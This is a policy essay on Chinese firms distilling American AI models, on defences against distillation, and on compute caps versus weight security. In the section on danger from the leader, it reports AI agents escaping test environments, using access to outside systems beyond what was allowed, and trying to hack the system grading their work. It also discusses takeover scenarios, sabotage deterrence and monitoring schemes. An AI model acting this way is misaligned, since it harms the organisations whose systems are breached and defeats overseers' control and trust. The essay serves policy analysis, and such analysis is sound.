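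Distillation works best for skills a model displays in text and a follower can check, such as coding, mathematics and using software tools. It works less well for knowledge the follower never asks about. Training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't always improve the student model, as Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said distilled models do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

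Distillation does not copy the teacher's safeguards along with its skills. Some safeguards are separate systems that monitor the teacher's conversations, and a follower has little reason to train its student on refusals. But dangerous skills may transfer even if no one asks the teacher about them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation helped a model towards dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student acquiring general reasoning ability, which it can apply to almost any task.

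### The campaigns against American models

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American AI models. They named six companies that had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

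The table combines the agencies' findings with Anthropic's counts of exchanges with its own model, Claude.

| Company | What the agencies say it did | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models for R1 and V3, from late 2024 | Over 150,000 (reported in February 2026); over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Over 3.4 million (reported in February); over 23 million from May to July |
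| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 for software engineering and customer service, late 2025 | Over 151 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Distilled reasoning and coding from Claude and Gemini for M2, late 2025 | Over 13 million (reported in February) |
| StepFun | Distilled Claude and GPT models for coding and agent tasks, late 2025 to early 2026 | No count given |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |

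American developers had been reporting such campaigns for months. In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of harvesting ChatGPT's answers, and Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba alone later made nine times as many in three months. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, rather than as training data.

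Buying a model's answers costs far less than the most expensive training runs, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and an assumed official price of $25 per million tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese users can get Claude for 70 to 90% less on a grey market. At that discount, the exchanges would have cost between $750,000 and $2.3 million.

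The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But by the same arithmetic, even 10 billion tokens of it would have cost only $250,000. The figure mainly leaves out the money American companies spent developing the models that gave the answers.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed reported them in February. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, and Moonshot had not responded when Park wrote *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (2026). China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation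 attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the accusers' evidence. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls, which would be harder to defend if Chinese developers had caught up by skill alone.

### How much the answers helped

The agencies judge the importance of distillation by the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how badly the companies wanted the answers but not how much the answers improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same base model with and without the answers. Anthropic comes closest, reporting that in its own research distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and agent skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It does not say how large the improvement was.

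Toner is more cautious than the agencies. In April 2026, before the largest campaigns, she told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and that other factors, including their own talent, matter at least as much.

The list of models in the official warning does little to settle whether DeepSeek built the original R1 by distillation. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either of these existed, so they could have helped only with later versions. The list also omits o1, the model whose reasoning R1 was meant to match.

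Kimi K3 shows that distillation can be useful even late in training. Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access on June 12, and the model returned to general sale on July 1, according to DW. When Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, Fable had been on general sale for less than four weeks in total. That was enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but far too little to collect answers and train a model of K3's size from the start. In its September report, Anthropic said Moonshot had mainly harvested answers from Opus, an older family of models that had been available for much longer.

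Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months, though nobody has shown how many. Anthropic's estimate that the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months assumes an end to both distillation and chip smuggling, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Z.ai's delayed model is better evidence that access to American models' answers matters. Tighter defences against distillation were reportedly part of the reason for the delay, but Z.ai was also losing access to chips at the time.

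A student model that only imitates its teacher will normally remain less capable. But a developer that is behind can combine the best skills of several teachers in one student and then improve it further with reinforcement learning, so the leader won't necessarily stay ahead.

### Defences and the trade in conversations

Developers first try to keep distillers from becoming customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. The grey market supplies foreign phone numbers, false documents and ways to pay. According to Uren, if those fail, its agents travel to poor countries to recruit real people to pass the checks. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. After Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

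Another defence is to look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of near-identical prompts or new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. That is a lot for a person, but an honest customer with a coding agent might send as many. Toner warns that stricter detection would also flag legitimate customers. The agencies' advice to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers has the same problem, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

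Developers also hide the model's reasoning, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a final answer. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning and keeps the original encrypted. Anthropic reports that several companies found ways to recover the full reasoning, and that it has since added further protections.

Anthropic has had some success protecting particular skills. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker. As with theft, one developer's protection is less effective if a follower can turn to another developer.

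None of this does much to stop companies from training on conversations that other people have already had with the model. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI companies. The Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller. Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

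In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six a day per account. The questions came from real people with work to do, so a system that looks for repetitive prompts or heavy use would find little. Hiding the model's reasoning makes these transcripts less valuable, but the final answers are still useful for training. Ordinary Chinese students and programmers pay for much of the grey market, so Uren expects it to survive anything short of an outright ban.

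Developers could catch more distillers by sharing what they know. They already exchange some information, but Toner says their lawyers advise them to limit it for fear of breaking competition law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify the rules. The government could also punish companies that distil. In June it planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to Uren.

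### Selling a model and containing it

Even if a developer secures its weights perfectly, selling access to the model can let others reproduce much of what it can do by training on its answers. The developer can sell access to fewer people, release the model later, or accept a shorter lead over competitors.

Restricting sales is the most effective barrier to distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected users. Restriction can fail, as it did when contractors gained access to Mythos Preview without permission, but a few hundred known customers are much easier to monitor than millions of strangers. Uren thinks the June export controls on Fable and Mythos 5 would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

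A leading developer that sold much less to prevent distillation would lose income that helps pay for its computing. It might then have to buy fewer chips and lose part of the advantage it was trying to protect. If its competitors kept selling models almost as good, followers would distil those instead.

How much a delay helps depends on how fast followers could train their own model. In the earlier example, a follower took 8 months to distil the leader's model and 15 to train an equal one. If nobody can steal the weights and the leader waits *d* months before selling the model,

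lead time = min(*d* + 8, 15)

Delaying release by four months gives a lead of 12 months, and delaying it by seven gives 15. A longer delay adds nothing to the lead, because the follower will have trained its own model by then. Delay also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence, such as software companies looking for flaws in their products, unless the developer gives them early access.

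Accepting a shorter lead is reasonable for models that can't yet do much harm. Anthropic took this view in October 2024, when it dropped protection against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard. That was fair for each model taken separately, but answers from a fairly harmless model can help a follower build the stronger base model it will later use to distil a dangerous model. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to about the time of Anthropic's change.

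A developer can sell a model widely while blocking answers about weapons and hacking. Z.ai's failure with Fable suggests that this can protect a specific skill, but Anthropic's finding about general reasoning suggests that it won't fully contain the danger. A follower can train a student on harmless answers about programming and mathematics and still make it better at biology. For a model that could design new weapons or automate AI research, restricting access is safer, at least until defenders have had time to prepare.

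Developers may come to prefer keeping their best models internal anyway, if they can earn more by using them to automate research than by selling access. Distillers couldn't query those models, but the public would also see less of what the best models can do. Toner wants developers to disclose how they use AI internally and how close they are to automating their own research.

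## What a compute cap does that weight security does not, and the reverse

A developer that keeps its best model internal stops others from distilling it, but it still has to control the model and decide what to do with it. The fifth premise of the argument for securing weights instead of capping compute is that the developer will use its lead time well and that its own model will not be the main danger.

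### Danger from the leader

The events of 2026 count against the second part of this premise. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. OpenAI was running the models itself, so preventing theft of the weights would not have stopped any of this. Amodei adds that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that graded their work, and that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

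The damage so far has been small. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how it could grow once AI does AI research without people. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole project went only ten times faster than before, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. They think losing control would be "highly likely and the default" for anyone who did this at full speed. Weight security would make it harder for such a model to spread, but it wouldn't stop the developer from building it, or from building it too fast.

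It is also doubtful that the leader will use its lead time well, and many of the people who would have to use it have explained why. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which reached 1,171 signatures. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

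The letter asks only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself or a compute cap. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. If the signatories are right about competitive pressure, a leading developer with secure weights will spend much of its lead time on staying ahead.

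A leader that keeps control of a very powerful model may still misuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a state could gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to impose its will on every other state. Good security would help that state keep its monopoly. Similar doubts apply to companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race. A government cap would restrain the leading company too, but if it took effect just after that company trained its best model, it could protect the company's lead by forbidding everyone else to train an equal one.

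### Where each policy works

| Task | Compute cap | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the leader from losing control of a new model | Yes, if the model needs more compute than the cap allows | A little, by making it harder for the model to copy itself out |
| Limit the power of whoever owns the leading model | Partly, by limiting how capable it is | No, and it helps the owner keep that power |
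| Slow a race | Yes, if it binds all the main competitors | Unclear |
| Keep others from training an equal model | Yes, for those it binds | No |
| Protect models that already exist | No | Yes |
| Keep track of how people use existing models | No | Yes, if every copy stays in a few monitored places |

A cap on new training can make existing models more attractive to thieves. Suppose every country limited training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, whose training used about 500 times that much, would still be on its developer's servers, and nobody could legally train a replacement. A newcomer could get a similar model only by stealing one or downloading one that had already been published.

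Barnett and colleagues observe that once dangerous models exist, governments have to focus on how people run them, and rules about training matter less. Such models may exist soon, if they don't already. A cap adopted now could stop models from becoming much more dangerous, but it would come too late to prevent some of the hacking ability they already have.

### The case against caps

The most obvious drawback of a cap is that people would wait longer for the benefits of better AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered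 the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion).

Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, but he says he would have rejected a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, he argues, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous AI. He thinks safety researchers can learn much more from today's models.

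The delay may also do less harm than this calculation suggests. A cap on training lets people keep using existing models, including for medical research. Parrack adds that slower development might not be slower overall, because safety failures have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release, which set it back by weeks to months.

A second objection is that governments could not check whether others were obeying the cap. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail for this reason. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the moratorium, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

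*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check a compute cap. They would first count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The data centre would record every job its chips ran. To check these records, inspectors would rerun some of the jobs in a facility that both sides trusted. They would then add up the chip-hours they could not account for, and the data centre would pass if the total was too small for a forbidden training run.

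How well inspectors can verify a compute cap depends heavily on its level. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a quarter of peak speed performs about 8×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) a year. Inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the chips' time over that year to rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, and almost 99.9% to rule out one of 10^24. At that speed, the cluster could not complete a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year.

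Developers could also spread a forbidden run across small, hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip cluster as an example of one that might contribute to such a run. On its own, a cluster of 5,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in nine days and 10^25 in three months, but would need about 25 years for 10^27. A lower cap prevents more danger but is harder to verify, because small clusters can exceed it sooner.

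One promising remedy is to slow the connections between chips. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside link would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the constant updates of a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the developer's code. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and interview researchers. Scher and Thiergart thought both were possible within a year, but they expected most of the technical methods to take years to develop.

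Barnett and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this work by stopping the production of new AI chips. A few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and rival states could monitor those factories more easily than each other's computing jobs. But existing chips would keep running, so the effect depends on when production stops. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If the forecast was right, much of that growth has already happened.

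The third objection concerns rivals that stay outside the agreement. Parrack considers the case where the United States slows down alone. He argues that its real advantage over China is its compute, which he puts at nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, and he estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might work only 1.9 times as fast. Even so, American developers could use twice as much compute for research as China has in total, and that would be only 22% of their own.

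The figure would be 40% at the five-to-one ratio in the older survey of supercomputers. Either way, the United States could cap its own research generously and still do more than China, as long as export controls held and nobody stole the results.

Better methods also let developers achieve more under the same cap, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts that would lower the cap whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. The panel would act only after somebody had found a more efficient method, so the cap would need a safety margin.

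Barnett and colleagues list harsher measures, such as banning some lines of research and tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for. Weight security also requires watching people, but mainly those who have chosen to work near the weights, whereas controlling research could mean watching scientists everywhere. This is a real drawback of trying to make a low cap last, and supporters of caps have not found an easy way to avoid it.

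### Why caps need secure weights

All five of the plans that Barnett and colleagues compare require controlling compute, and most also require securing existing models and restricting the publication of new ones.

Secure weights also make it possible to monitor how people use a model. Scher and Thiergart explain that to do this, inspectors have to know about every running copy and make sure that the agreed safeguards operate on each one, so a single unknown copy defeats both aims. They consider several ways to keep track of copies. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them. It could also keep one layer of the network in a central, monitored data centre, so that nobody could run the model without it. Alternatively, governments could restrict what nearly all the world's AI chips may run.

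Scher and Thiergart find it most promising to lock the weights inside a few monitored locations, and guess that this would take one to five years. The security would have to be stricter than a developer needs against thieves, because the developer or its government might want to run a secret copy. This method works only for models whose weights have not already gotten out. If a model can run on ordinary home computers, they think governments probably cannot control its use at all.

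Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "model locking" alongside compute caps built into chips. In Barnett and colleagues' version of this idea, developers would make models that run only on specific hardware, so a thief who copied the weights could not easily use them elsewhere. The same chips could then enforce both policies by blocking oversized training runs and stolen models. But Barnett and colleagues put model locking at their lowest level of readiness, below techniques that have functional prototypes for some purposes. They rate ordinary weight security one level higher and compute thresholds one level above that.

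Scher and Thiergart also make a careful case for relying on security instead of an agreement between states. They write that if strong export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could, at least in the short term, control frontier AI through domestic regulation without fear that others would develop it elsewhere. Security would then make a treaty unnecessary, but the government would still have to regulate the leading developers at home. Because Chinese developers are close behind American ones, the short term might last less than a year.

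### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a way to restrain the leader without a treaty. It predicts that if a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that no major state will try if all of them understand this danger. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

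A rival could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or steal its weights. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect itself from all these attacks. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 restricting missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable.

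The threat of sabotage works like an unwritten cap. Nobody has to negotiate a number of FLOP, and better training methods don't erode the limit, because rivals respond to how dangerous a project seems. But because the limit is unwritten, a state might mistake an ordinary commercial model for a bid for dominance, or notice a real bid too late. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which helps hide the saboteur, but a developer that blames a software bug will start again. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make their intentions clear, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

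The rest of the plan is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track where they went and use software in the chips to confirm which country they were in. AI companies would secure their weights against well-funded terrorists and against employees who might leak a model out of conviction. The major states would also agree not to publish the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

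Hendrycks and colleagues reject securing model weights against the most capable states. They say it would take years of extreme effort, make escalation more likely, and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese citizens who make up more than a tenth of research staff at most American AI companies.

This is close to the opposite of the plan behind SL5, which assumes that the leader should be safe from the strongest attackers. The choice between them depends partly on whom one fears most. A state that steals a model may well guard its copy, whereas anyone can use a published one, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right to treat publication as worse. But a state that has secretly copied a model capable of AI research can speed up its own programme without a large, visible project that rivals could sabotage. The only good response their plan offers to that kind of theft is espionage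 by the other side.

### Slowing the leader to slow the follower

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limits that the United States could impose alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that these limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal, and worse methods to steal.

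How much Chinese developers would slow depends on how much of their progress comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which can't be determined from today's gap.

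Suppose the leader makes 12 months of progress a year at full speed. A follower makes 6 months of progress a year on its own, plus half of whatever progress the leader makes.

| | Leader at full speed (12 months of progress a year) | Leader at half speed (6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the leader's progress leaks | Follower makes 12, so the gap stays the same | Follower makes 9, so the gap shrinks by 3 months a year |
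| Nothing leaks | Follower makes 6, so the gap grows by 6 months a year | Follower makes 6, so the gap stays the same |

When the leader's work leaks to the follower, halving the leader's speed slows the follower by a quarter, as Lifland and colleagues expect. The leader loses some of its lead, which it would keep if nothing leaked. Stopping all leaks would take much more than weight security, because distillation and the spread of methods are probably bigger leaks at present than weight theft. But a leader that wants to slow down still has good reason to secure its work first.

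Lifland and colleagues set out four possible rules in August 2026. The government could temporarily forbid companies from improving their best models, for instance by making them use all their compute to serve customers. It could instead require them to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for secret work on new capabilities. It could let them automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, a much longer wait than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal. Or outside assessors could keep the risk from each company below a set maximum. Their example is a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year.

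In November two members of the group published a more specific plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would limit companies to spending 15% of their compute on research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting this limit in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research) by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as an international agreement.

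A cap on a training run applies to the operations used to make one model, while the 15% limit also covers experiments, data generation and AI agents that do research. At OpenAI in 2024, the final training runs of released models used only about a tenth of research and development compute, so most of the company's research could have continued under a training cap. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, which cuts back a little less than the 15% limit would require, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%.

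The 15% limit is a share of a company's compute, however, so it does not cap the absolute amount spent on capabilities. A company with a million H100s running at a quarter of peak speed could still put about 1.2×10^27 FLOP a year into capabilities, enough for two training runs the size of Grok 4's. If its stock of chips doubled every year, its allowance after about two years would equal 64% of its original compute. The limit would slow capabilities work for a year or two, but it could not permanently prevent a particular dangerous model from being built.

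To check compliance, each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that companies could cheat by using outside compute or mislabelling their research. They think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the slowdown but not ruin it. Auditing with that error would be too imprecise to enforce a low training cap, because 6% of a 100,000-chip cluster's yearly output is enough for a run of almost 5×10^25 FLOP.

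The plan would also create new work for security staff. The logs would include the code and data behind each research job, so a spy who stole them might learn most of the company's methods. In the illustrative company, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Distillers could then collect many more answers, though from models that were improving more slowly.

### Whether security calms a race

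A leader that expects thieves to copy its model within months gains little by slowing down. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by theft or distillation, and sees slower development as a chance to fix this. Once its work was secure, the leader would have room to slow down, as in the bottom row of the example.

That row also shows how security could intensify a race. At full speed, the leader gained no ground when half its progress leaked, but it gains six months a year without leaks, so it has more reason to race. A company that has promised to delay when clearly ahead might use security to slow down, but a government that wants the biggest possible advantage might speed up instead.

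A rival state that can't steal the leader's model could give up, but it could also put more money and chips into its own programme, much as American export controls have encouraged China to invest in making its own chips. Or it could turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of possible attacks starts with spying, theft and secret tampering, all of which SL5 security is designed to prevent. A frightened rival would then have fewer covert options before openly attacking a power plant. It would also know less about what the leader was doing, and might assume the worst.

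None of this applies to criminals or terrorists, who have no frontier programme to speed up and whom every major state wants to keep out. Against states, security is more likely to calm a race if rivals have another way to learn that the leader is holding back. Inspectors checking a compute cap could give them that assurance, but SL5 rules try to keep people such as foreign inspectors away from the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspector.
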